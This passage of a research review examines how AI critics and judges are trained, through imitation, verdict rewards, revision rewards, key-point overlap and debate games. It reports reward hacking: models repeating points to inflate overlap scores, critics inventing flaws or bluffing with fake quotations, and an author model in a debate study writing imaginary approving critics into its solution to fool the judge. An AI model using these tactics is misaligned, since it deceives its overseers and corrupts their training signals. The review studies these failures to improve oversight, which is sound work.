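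The researchers then split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for three passes through each training set. All five judges had lower ranking errors on their test critiques than the untrained model. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained judges often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 but were still worse than Opus 4.8.

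A longer run suggests that three passes were too few. The researchers trained a judge on one of the splits for twelve passes. They held out a quarter of the training positions for validation, which left 262 critiques for training instead of 343.

| Judge on this split | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 passes | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
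| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Twelve passes roughly halved the original English error, even with less data. The final error is close to Opus 4.8's 0.050, but the Opus figure came from a separate small evaluation, so the comparison does not show that the two are equally good. The result also comes from a single split, and the test critiques have the same sources and mostly the same human rater as the training critiques. It is unclear how well the judge would do on critiques from a different model, or against a different expert.

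It is still encouraging that training worked with so little data. *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (Tchuindjo and Khattab) likewise reports that language models can learn to predict fine-grained scores from text, including rubric grades, with limited task-specific training data. The LMCA researchers conclude that Qwen already had much of the ability it needed and that training brought it out.

### Worthless critiques and who wrote them

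Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. On one test split, the researchers looked at critiques the expert had scored 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen scored about 17 of the model-written critiques and 4 of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. It may have scored fluent or confident writing as if it were good argument. But the human-written critiques also averaged 0.62, so a bias toward model-written prose can explain only part of Qwen's leniency.

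LMCA's selection of model-written critiques favoured ones that judges tend to overrate, which could also explain the difference. Suppose that judges overrate 10% of all worthless critiques, whoever wrote them. If the team then picks model-written critiques that some judge has overrated, the overrated share of worthless model-written critiques in the dataset will exceed 10%, even if style doesn't affect any judge's ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Experts could distinguish the two explanations by rating a random sample of model-written critiques that no judge had filtered.

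The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the lower ranking error. It would also be zero for a judge that had stopped giving high scores to anything, and the table omits the averages after training, which would help check for this. A judge cannot lower its ranking error by making all its scores more moderate.

It could lower it by learning to recognise the source, however, because the model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models wrote half the critiques, that these average 0.2 while the rest average 0.45, and that the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.3. A judge that gives one score to everything a model seems to have written and a higher score to everything else would have a correlation with the experts of

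(0.5 × 0.25) / 0.3 ≈ 0.42

or 42 points on the leaderboard, without following a single argument. Comparing only critiques of the same position would not fully solve this, since a position can have critiques from both sources.

A judge like this would be of little use for training a critic with reinforcement learning. All the critiques in a GRPO group come from the same model, so lowering the score of every model-written critique would leave the differences within the group unchanged. For this purpose, the most relevant test of a judge is its ranking error on model-written critiques alone.

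### Rewritten and translated critiques

The researchers also tested whether the trained judges depended on wording, using rewritten critiques and Mandarin translations. The trained judges kept their advantage over the untrained model on the rewritten critiques, but in Mandarin they did worse than it on two of the five splits. Stopping training early may partly explain this, since the judge trained for twelve passes in the longer run did almost as well in Mandarin as in English.

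The advantage of the judges trained for three passes did not shrink when the phrases typical of weak critiques changed, so these judges had probably not just memorised those phrases.

The researchers also found that a rewritten critique received almost the same rating as the original. This is weaker evidence, because a judge can make the same mistake about every version of a text. Rewritten critiques also received almost the same ratings before training, when Qwen was giving some worthless critiques 0.9 or more.

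*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that paraphrasing a critique preserves many cues other than wording. The rewritten critique may still have the same length, make the same number of points, and begin with the same concession. A judge that had learned to prefer one detailed objection to a list of short ones would score the original, the paraphrase and the translation the same way, whether or not the objection was valid.

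Testing whether the judge scores the argument would require changing the reasoning while keeping the style. The two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument come close to this, since they open with nearly the same sentence but give different reasons. A judge that scores the reasoning should rate them far apart, while one that scores style would have little basis for doing so except that the successful objection is longer.

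## Training a critic on examples, verdicts and revisions

Developers can reward a critic based on a judge's ratings, but many have used signals that are easier to obtain or check. They train the critic on examples of good critiques, reward it for a correct verdict, or reward it when the author model gives a good answer after reading the critique.

A critic trained on examples, verdicts or revisions can earn credit without making a valid objection. The studies below cover mathematics, code, writing and general requests to assistants, but none trained a critic specifically on philosophical argument.

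### Imitating written critiques

In supervised fine-tuning, the critic reads a task *x* and a position *y*, and learns to produce a critique *c* that someone else has written. In simplified form, the loss that *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) minimises over *N* examples is

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

where *p* is the probability the critic assigns to the written critique. This probability is a product over tokens, so the word that identifies the faulty step counts no more than any other word. Suppose a critic gives a probability of 0.9 to 99 tokens of a critique and 0.1 to the one token that names the faulty premise. Raising that token's probability to 1 would lower the loss by 2.3. Raising the other 99 from 0.9 to 0.93 would lower it by about 3.2, so a slightly better imitation of the style is worth more than getting the premise right.

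Good examples are also expensive, so developers often have models write them. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran each piece of code against its tests and gave the results to the model that wrote the example critiques. If the code passed, they asked the model for brief praise. If it failed completely, they suggested starting again, and if it failed some tests, they included the error message and the failed test in the prompt. They then removed these hints and trained a critic to write the same critiques from the code alone.

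Training the critic to imitate example critiques improved its verdicts but did not make its critiques more useful. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the author model solved 7.88% of problems at the first attempt and 8.36% after critiques, whether these came from the imitation-trained critic or the untrained model. With the trained critic, the author model fixed more wrong solutions but also broke about 38% of the right ones, compared with 23% for the untrained critic. One possible reason is that the example critiques came from a model with access to the test results. A critic that imitates them may learn to sound equally certain without that information.

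Imitation can also produce a critic that rarely objects. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and comment on each of its own steps, using 5,056 examples with comments by GPT-5. After this training, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones.

### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

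Reinforcement learning can use human critiques without training the critic to reproduce their wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* with models that read two answers to a request, write a critique comparing them, and choose the better one. Researchers call these generative reward models because developers can use their choices as rewards when training other models. The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and explained why.

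During training, GPT-5 mini picks out the core points in the human critique and in the model's critique, and measures their overlap *S* with an F1 score. The reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the model chooses the worse answer,
- 1 if it chooses the better answer and *S* is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if it chooses the better answer and *S* is above 0.5,

where λ is a bonus between 0 and 1.

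Suppose the human critique makes two core points and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the model doesn't get the bonus. This is true even if its other two points identify real flaws that the person didn't mention. If the person has made a mistake, the model gets credit for repeating it. The human critique serves as an answer key, and it has the same weakness as the incomplete key that changed the winner of the critical questions competition.

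A key helps because comparing two critiques is easier than judging one. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tested several ways of recovering the labels. GPT-5 mini matched 24 of the labels when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 42 when it instead compared core points with the human critique. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 36 and 45. Although the sample is small, the differences are large.

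The models also learned to exploit the overlap score. When the team rewarded recall alone, the model learned to list far too many points, and its benchmark results got worse. F1 penalises extra points, but after longer training the model began to repeat the same ones, which could raise its score. Suppose the human critique makes four points, and the model makes six, two of which match. Its F1 is 0.4. If it states each matching point four times and the scorer counts every repeat, 8 of its 12 points match. Precision rises to 2/3 while recall stays at 1/2, so F1 rises to 0.57, which is enough for the bonus. The team then instructed the scorer to check for repetition first.

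Human critiques are scarce, so Wang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the bonus for examples that had none. They had to keep updating this network during training because its accuracy fell as the critiques changed. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques, and rewarding the verdict alone on the rest, worked worse than never giving the bonus.

On seven benchmarks that test whether a model picks the better answer, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives an overall score of 64.8% for the first model, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

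### Matching a list of key points

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that lists the key points a good critique should cover. They had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs of answers, and this model can write a list for the others too. A second model then checks the critique against the list and labels each key point as matched, missing (or only partly covered), or misstated. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with these labels, then

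precision = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

recall = *m* / (*m* + *u* + *e*)

and combining them as an F1 score gives

Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique that covers three of five points correctly, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. As in the previous method, the model receives this score, multiplied by a weight, as a bonus only if it also chooses the better answer.

Unusually, this "precision" counts only mistakes about points on the list. If the critic adds ten invented objections about other points, *m*, *u* and *e* stay the same and so does the score, whereas the overlap score that Wang and colleagues use would fall. Raising real flaws that are missing from the list also has no effect on Keypoint-F1, but it lowers the overlap score. Li and colleagues found that their critiques were about as long as those from other methods, so the trained model doesn't seem to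 have exploited this by padding its critiques.

When every attempt in a group chooses the worse answer, all the rewards are 0, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then gives the model one of its failed critiques, along with the key points and their labels but not the correct choice, and prompts it to try again. If the new attempt chooses the better answer, it replaces the failed one in the group.

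Li and colleagues trained two models with each of several methods and tested how often the models chose the better answer. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, not all of which the previous study used.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reward with overlap bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
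| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The overlap bonus made almost no difference here, so its benefit in the earlier study may have depended on the model or the training data. EnGRICH did better, though part of the gain came from its extra attempts rather than its reward. Removing only Keypoint-F1 from the reward lowered Gemma's average from 70.3% to 68.2%.

The effect on the critiques was larger. With the full method, 17% of Gemma's correct choices came with a critique that had little overlap with the human one, compared with 26% without Keypoint-F1. This shows that the reward made critiques more like those in HelpSteer3, as intended. It's weaker evidence that they were more often valid, because a critique can differ from the human one and still be right. When other models used the critiques to revise answers, those from EnGRICH led to larger improvements than those from the other methods, which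 is better evidence of validity.

### Rewarding the correct verdict

If *v* is the critic's verdict and *z* is the position's right-or-wrong label, the verdict reward is

*r* = 1 if *v* = *z*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the problem asks for the original price. The solution says that 20% of £40 is £8, so the original price was £48. The correct answer is £50, because £40 is 80% of the original price. Four critiques of this solution might be:

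| Critique | Verdict | Valid? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount is 20% of the original price, not of £40. | wrong | yes | 1 |
| 20% of £40 is £10, not £8, so the price was £50. | wrong | no | 1 |
| The calculation is correct. | right | no | 0 |
| Adding back the discount gives £48, as stated. | right | no | 0 |

The second critique contains an invented arithmetic error but gets the same reward as the first. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so under GRPO the first two critiques each get an advantage of 1 and the other two get −1. Training therefore reinforces the invented flaw and the real one equally. The critic might have solved the problem itself, found that its answer differed, and made up a reason. If all four critiques had called the solution wrong, their advantages would all have been zero, and training would not have favoured the valid one.

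Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model and a person compare two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Both prefer the first answer, the model for its structure and the person because the second contains historical errors. The model's verdict is right and would receive full reward, even though its critique wrongly describes both answers as factually correct.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with a critique that didn't match the human one. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on verdicts. As with EnGRICH, some of these critiques may have been valid but different from the human one. When models solved mathematics problems, by contrast, a correct answer very rarely came with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference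 to the number of possible answers, since a model can easily pick the better of two answers by accident but is unlikely to solve a mathematics problem that way.

That reassurance doesn't apply to critics of mathematics. Solving a problem requires producing the right number, but a critic only has to call the solution "right" or "wrong", so it can guess as easily as a model comparing two essays.

Verdict rewards can still teach a critic to notice that something is wrong. Xu and colleagues used one after an imitation stage had left their model approving nearly everything. The model writes a comment and a verdict after each step of its solution, but the reward depends only on its verdict on the final answer. This reward applies only to the tokens of the comments, while a separate reward for solving the problem applies to the whole text. After this training, the model rejected 42.6% of its wrong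 answers, up from 11.4%, and 10.2% of its correct ones, up from 1.2%. It also solved more problems after training, so the before and after figures don't cover identical sets of answers.

The researchers expected that rewarding the last verdict would improve the earlier ones, because a false judgement along the way often leads to a wrong one at the end. The model did better at judging individual steps than seven separate models built for that purpose, but the step labels came from GPT-5 mini and not from people. They also measured only whether the model called each step right or wrong, so a made-up explanation for a correct judgement would not have lowered its score. (*Critique-Coder* (2025) uses verdict rewards for a different purpose, to improve a model's own coding and reasoning.)

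### Rewarding a better answer

In CTRL, Xie and colleagues followed their imitation stage with a revision reward. The author model writes some code, the critic comments on it, and the author rewrites it. The critic's reward is 1 if the new code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. For each piece of code, the critic writes a group of critiques, the author revises the code once for each, and GRPO compares the results. Only the critic is trained, and neither model has access to the tests.

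The critic and the author both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training used 18,820 programming problems and began with the imitation stage described above. The table shows the effect of one revision on CodeContests, as percentages of all problems.

| Feedback to the author | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | – | – | 7.88 |
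| Critique by the untrained model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Critique after imitation only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Critique by GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| Critique after CTRL | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| Critique by the untrained model with test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |

Criticising its own work barely helped the untrained model. The CTRL critic fixed about as many solutions as GPT-4o did but broke fewer than half as many. It was as useful as an untrained critic that could see the test results. CTRL trained the critic for a single revision, but five rounds of critique and revision raised the author model's score to 16.24%, compared with 9.21% when the untrained model criticised itself.

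The gains were smaller on the other two coding benchmarks, where one revision with CTRL was about one percentage point better than self-critique. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger author, raising its score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with its own critiques (34.82%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

CTRL's critiques led to bigger code changes than self-critique did. They also led to slower programs. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised solutions timed out, compared with 10.5% of the first attempts. Since the reward also covers advice, a critic can earn full credit by describing a completely different solution, without explaining what was wrong with the old one.

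### How a revision can mislead

In the shirt problem, a revision reward can rank the two critiques the wrong way round. The invented objection, that 20% of £40 is £10, includes the right answer, so an author that copies the £50 will be correct and the critic gets 1. The valid objection is only that the discount is a share of the original price. A weak author may not know how to use this and try another wrong calculation, in which case the critic gets 0. A stronger author would probably get £50 from either critique, and perhaps from just being asked to check its work. The critic also gets 1 if the first answer was already correct and the author ignores a false alarm.

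Chance adds to the problem. Suppose that an author solves a problem 20% of the time after a useless critique and 60% of the time after a good one, and revises once after each. The good critique gets the higher reward with probability

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

and the useless one gets the higher reward with probability

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

The two critiques tie in the remaining 44% of cases. Over many examples the good critique will win more often, but each comparison carries little information. Xie and colleagues say this variance is a central difficulty of training with revisions. They first tried an algorithm that uses another network to predict the reward, but its predictions were too noisy and training was unstable. They then chose GRPO because it doesn't need these predictions.

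### Critics that approve or object too often

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a more systematic failure when they trained a critic on revisions alone. They tried three versions of the reward, using grade-school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

| First answer | Revised answer | Correctness reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
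| wrong | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The correctness and change rewards made the critic too cautious. It learned to protect correct answers, but didn't get much better at helping the author fix wrong ones. For any given first answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant, so they favour the same critiques. With the correction reward, the critic helped fix more wrong answers but kept causing the author to change correct ones.

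The sizes of the rewards help to explain this. Imagine a critic that thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is wrong. If it approves, the author changes nothing. If it objects, the author fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and breaks a right one 50% of the time. The expected correctness reward is 0.7 for approving and

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44

for objecting, so the critic should approve. Under the correction reward, approving is worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while objecting is worth

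0.3 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.16

and the critic should object. It knows equally little about the answer in both cases. Learning to recognise wrong answers would earn more under either reward, but becoming generally more approving or more critical is probably easier to learn. In the experiment, each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right answers or wrong ones, and made its verdicts on the others worse.

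The results for CTRL's code critic partly fit this pattern. The F1 score for its verdicts, averaged over passing and failing solutions, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 when it learned to imitate example critiques that reflected the test results. Reinforcement learning on revisions then raised the score only to 69.1, but greatly reduced the number of correct solutions the author broke when revising. A critic can therefore become less harmful without giving much better verdicts.

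### Adding a verdict reward

The remedy that Xi and colleagues propose is to train verdicts first and revisions second. In the first stage, the critic earns the verdict reward. In the second stage, it earns

correctness of the revised answer + 0.2 × verdict reward − penalty

where the penalty grows as the critic's output probabilities move away from those at the end of the first stage. This discourages it from losing its skill at verdicts while it learns to give useful advice. (The first stage has a similar penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained critic.)

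The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers after revision, followed by the percentage of correct verdicts. For the CTRL row, Xi and colleagues applied CTRL's revision-only training to mathematics.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 / – | 75.7 / – | 63.4 / – |
| Imitation | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
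| CTRL | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

Critique-RL did best on every measure, with a particularly large lead on verdicts. Across the three sets, it raised the author's accuracy by an average of 9.0 points compared with having no critic. It also gained an average of 5.7 points on two sets not used in training. On AQuA, where many of the verdicts were wrong, the author did worse with the imitation-trained critic than with no critic.

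Better verdicts did not automatically mean better revisions. On MATH with the smaller 3B model, training on verdicts alone raised verdict accuracy from 66.5% after imitation to 78.7%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The full method reached 82.8% and 48.6%. Without the verdict reward and the penalty in the second stage, the figures were 77.7% and 47.3%. The order of the stages seems less important, since omitting the first stage but keeping the combined reward still gave 79.7% and 47.6%.

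Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an external checker that decided which answers were wrong, so the critics only had to give useful feedback. Critique-RL still led to the best revisions, so its advantage didn't come only from judging which answers were wrong. But nobody in these tests checked whether the objections were correct. The critique with the invented error in the shirt problem would earn both parts of the reward, because its verdict is correct and the author can copy the right answer.

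### Reading the critique and the revision together

For creative writing and other tasks without an answer key, Kim and colleagues trained critics with three different rewards, all of which came from the same model judge, gpt-oss-120B:

- **Critique alone:** the judge rates the critique without seeing the revision.
- **Improvement alone:** the judge compares the first draft with the revision without considering whether the critique caused the change.
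- **Both together:** the judge checks whether the author improved the text by acting on a valid critique, and whether the result still fits the request. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the combined reward.

In each case, the critic and the author were separate copies of Qwen3-8B. To compare the trained critics, the researchers used the same drafts and the same author each time and changed only the feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a benchmark of creative and practical writing.

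| Feedback to the author | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A critique of a different text | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| No critique, only a second attempt | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on the critique alone | 74.23 | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on the improvement alone | 74.44 | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on both together | 75.11 | 2.78 |

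About a third of the best critic's gain would have happened without any critique, because a second attempt alone added 0.97 points. Beyond that, the critics trained on the critique alone, the improvement alone and both together added 0.93, 1.14 and 1.81 points respectively. Many other revision experiments compare the revised answer only with the first draft, so the gain they attribute to the critic includes the effect of a second attempt. The content of the critique also matters, since critiques that the best critic wrote for different texts helped less than no critique.

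The three rewards ranked in the same order when the researchers used the critics' revisions to train the author itself. The author's unaided score rose to 75.18, 75.63 and 75.96, in the order of the last three rows. These differences are small, and the reported uncertainty covers only repeated sampling from one trained model, so training each critic again could change the order. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred what the author wrote after training with the combined reward to what it wrote after training with gpt-oss-120B's critiques, by 35 to 7 with 7 ties. They did not compare the three rewards with one another, so that ranking rests only on scores from model judges.

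The best critic also depends on the author. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting point with the combined reward, each with a different author, then used each one to train the 8B author. The critic trained with a 3B author raised the 8B author's score by 2.29 points, the one trained with a 4B author by 2.75, and the one trained with the 8B author by 3.63. A revision reward therefore partly teaches a critic what one author can act on. This is useful if that author will use the critiques, but an objection can be valid even if the author is too weak to fix the flaw.

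The combined reward still relies on the judge to decide whether the weakness was real. To check that the reward wasn't specific to one judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake, and no humans rated whether these critiques were valid.

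## Training a critic to convince a judge

Developers can also train a critic by making it compete with the author model. The author proposes a solution, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge, usually another language model, accepts or rejects it. If the author's reward is *r*, the critic's reward is

1 − *r*

so the critic gains whatever the author loses. Researchers call games of this kind debates. The reward requires no answer key and no human critiques, so developers could in principle use it for philosophy or research plans. The experiments so far have mostly used mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where researchers can check afterwards whether the judge was right.

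### What the reward encourages

Supporters of debate hope that exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), competition gives models a reason to find and explain subtle flaws that a judge would miss for lack of expertise, care or time. This depends on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. If they do, a model facing a capable critic should get the highest reward by giving a solution with no flaws to expose.

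The weakness is that 1 − *r* doesn't depend on whether the objection is valid. The numbers below are invented. Each is the chance that a judge rejects a solution after reading that kind of critique, and is also the critic's expected reward.

| The critic's message | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw found | 5% | 40% |
| An invented flaw | 15% | 60% |
| The real flaw | – | 85% |

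The critic does best by reporting the real flaw when the solution is wrong, but when the solution is correct, inventing a flaw earns three times as much reward as admitting there is none. Training would therefore teach the critic to report real flaws where it can find them and invent flaws where it can't. A verdict reward would give nothing for objecting to a correct solution, but it needs a label for each solution.

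A critic that always objects can still help train the author, because the author learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. With the numbers in the table, a judge that hears only "no flaw found" accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, a difference of 35 percentage points. If the critic always objects, and finds the real flaw whenever there is one, the judge accepts 85% of right solutions and 15% of wrong ones, which doubles the difference to 70 points. But if the judge believed every objection and rejected 95% of right and wrong solutions alike, both would earn the same reward and the author would learn nothing. The method therefore depends on how well the judge can recognise invented flaws.

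### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the game on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training with rewards from a model judge.) A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both author and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises its training.

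The researchers compared training with no critic, training with one critique, and training with a critique followed by the author's rebuttal. In a fourth version, a program replaced the judge and compared the final answer with an answer key. The other versions used the key only to measure results.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and *r* was the share of votes for the author. If the judge accepted the solution in six votes, the author earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only their final text. It was instructed to decide whether the author's final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and longer ones were penalized.

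The critic received one of two prompts. The first called it an "Honest Broker" with a duty to the truth. It told the critic to explain the one error that made the answer wrong or, if it found none, to confirm that the solution was correct. The second asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic found no flaw, this prompt told it not to say so, since it might have missed one, and to tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the most attention.

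| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| One critique | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Training with the answer key shows roughly how well the author could do if every reward were correct. The critic recovered a share of the gap between this and training with no critic:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

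This share is uncertain because both differences are small. If accuracy with a critic were 73.7%, the lower end of its interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be about 23%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating several attempts at the same problem as independent makes their statistics overconfident. The answer-key result also comes from only one run.

After the peak, accuracy declined with further training when there was no critic, but levelled off when there was one. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because a developer working on a task with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

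To find out whether the author was fooling the judge, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the key. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Let *TP* be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the right ones it rejects. The coefficient is

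(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

For example, suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.64. If later in training the judge accepts 74 of the right solutions and 22 of the wrong ones, the author's average reward rises from 0.78 to 0.96, but the coefficient falls to 0.24. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern without a critic, but with one, the judge's correlation with the key stayed stable for much longer.

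One solution from late in the training without a critic shows how the author fooled the judge. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 is done. The problem asks in how many orders the secretary could type the remaining letters. The author answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. The author's text then included imaginary comments from a critic who could find no flaw and a judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

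About 90% of the author's solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic in the game, the author did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### What the critic learned

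Early in training, the critic often acknowledged that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The prompt made no difference to this. Critics given the "Honest Broker" instructions were told to be honest about right solutions, but they learned to raise the same petty objections as critics told to attack, because the reward favored objections.

Some of the trained critic's objections were good. In one debate, the author had to find the smallest value of an expression and calculated it from an extreme value of an intermediate quantity. The critic pointed out, within its 100 words, that no three positive numbers could produce that extreme value. This was the real error, and the judge rejected the solution. In another debate, the author correctly found two solutions to a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed that the author had contradicted itself in handling a special case.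 The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

The critic relied on two strategies. It pointed to steps that the author had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

The critic did far better in preliminary runs without a word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long texts, one of the biases that make model judges lenient towards fluent critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post with the same title as the paper, that the author's accuracy collapsed in these runs. A collapse would be expected if the judge rejected nearly every solution, because right solutions would then earn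 no more reward than wrong ones. Neither account gives figures for these runs.

The word limits stopped the critic from taking over the game. Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so longer critiques seem to have neither helped nor hurt the author much. At 150 words, however, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the game. The researchers did not report any limit above 150 words, so we don't know how high the limit must be for the critic to take over.

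Some valid objections don't fit within the word limit. Kenton and colleagues note that the critic may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to follow. The limit would probably be a bigger problem in philosophy, where a critic with 100 words might not have room to address both readings of an ambiguous text.

The critiques were worse when the judge was weaker. In further runs, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution or false claims that the author had misread the problem, and these easily swayed the judge. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. Even so, the author was more accurate than when the weak judge worked without a critic. A rebuttal from the author had not helped with the standard judge, but with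 the weak judge it raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with one critique.

The researchers also told a critic to make the weak judge reach the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this, presumably because the invented errors misled the judge. The author's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic, so that improvement is a poor measure of whether the critic's objections are valid.

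Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the method may be working correctly even when the critic lies, because after training they keep only the author's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts. They still found the trained critic disappointing, because many of its critiques consisted of capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. The author's higher accuracy is not evidence that the game produces a critic that can help people check work.

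### Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To find out whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, on solutions by a fixed author, and tried two rewards based on the answer key.

The first was a verdict reward, with the critic acting as the judge. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't trained on. The second depended on whether the critic convinced the model judge of the true verdict. If *r* is again the share of votes for the author, this reward amounts to

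*r* if the solution is right, and 1 − *r* if it is wrong

This reward is the same as in the debate game for wrong solutions but reversed for right ones, so the critic gains by persuading the judge to accept a right solution and loses by inventing a flaw in it. The reversal removes the main incentive to lie, but the critic improved only slowly.

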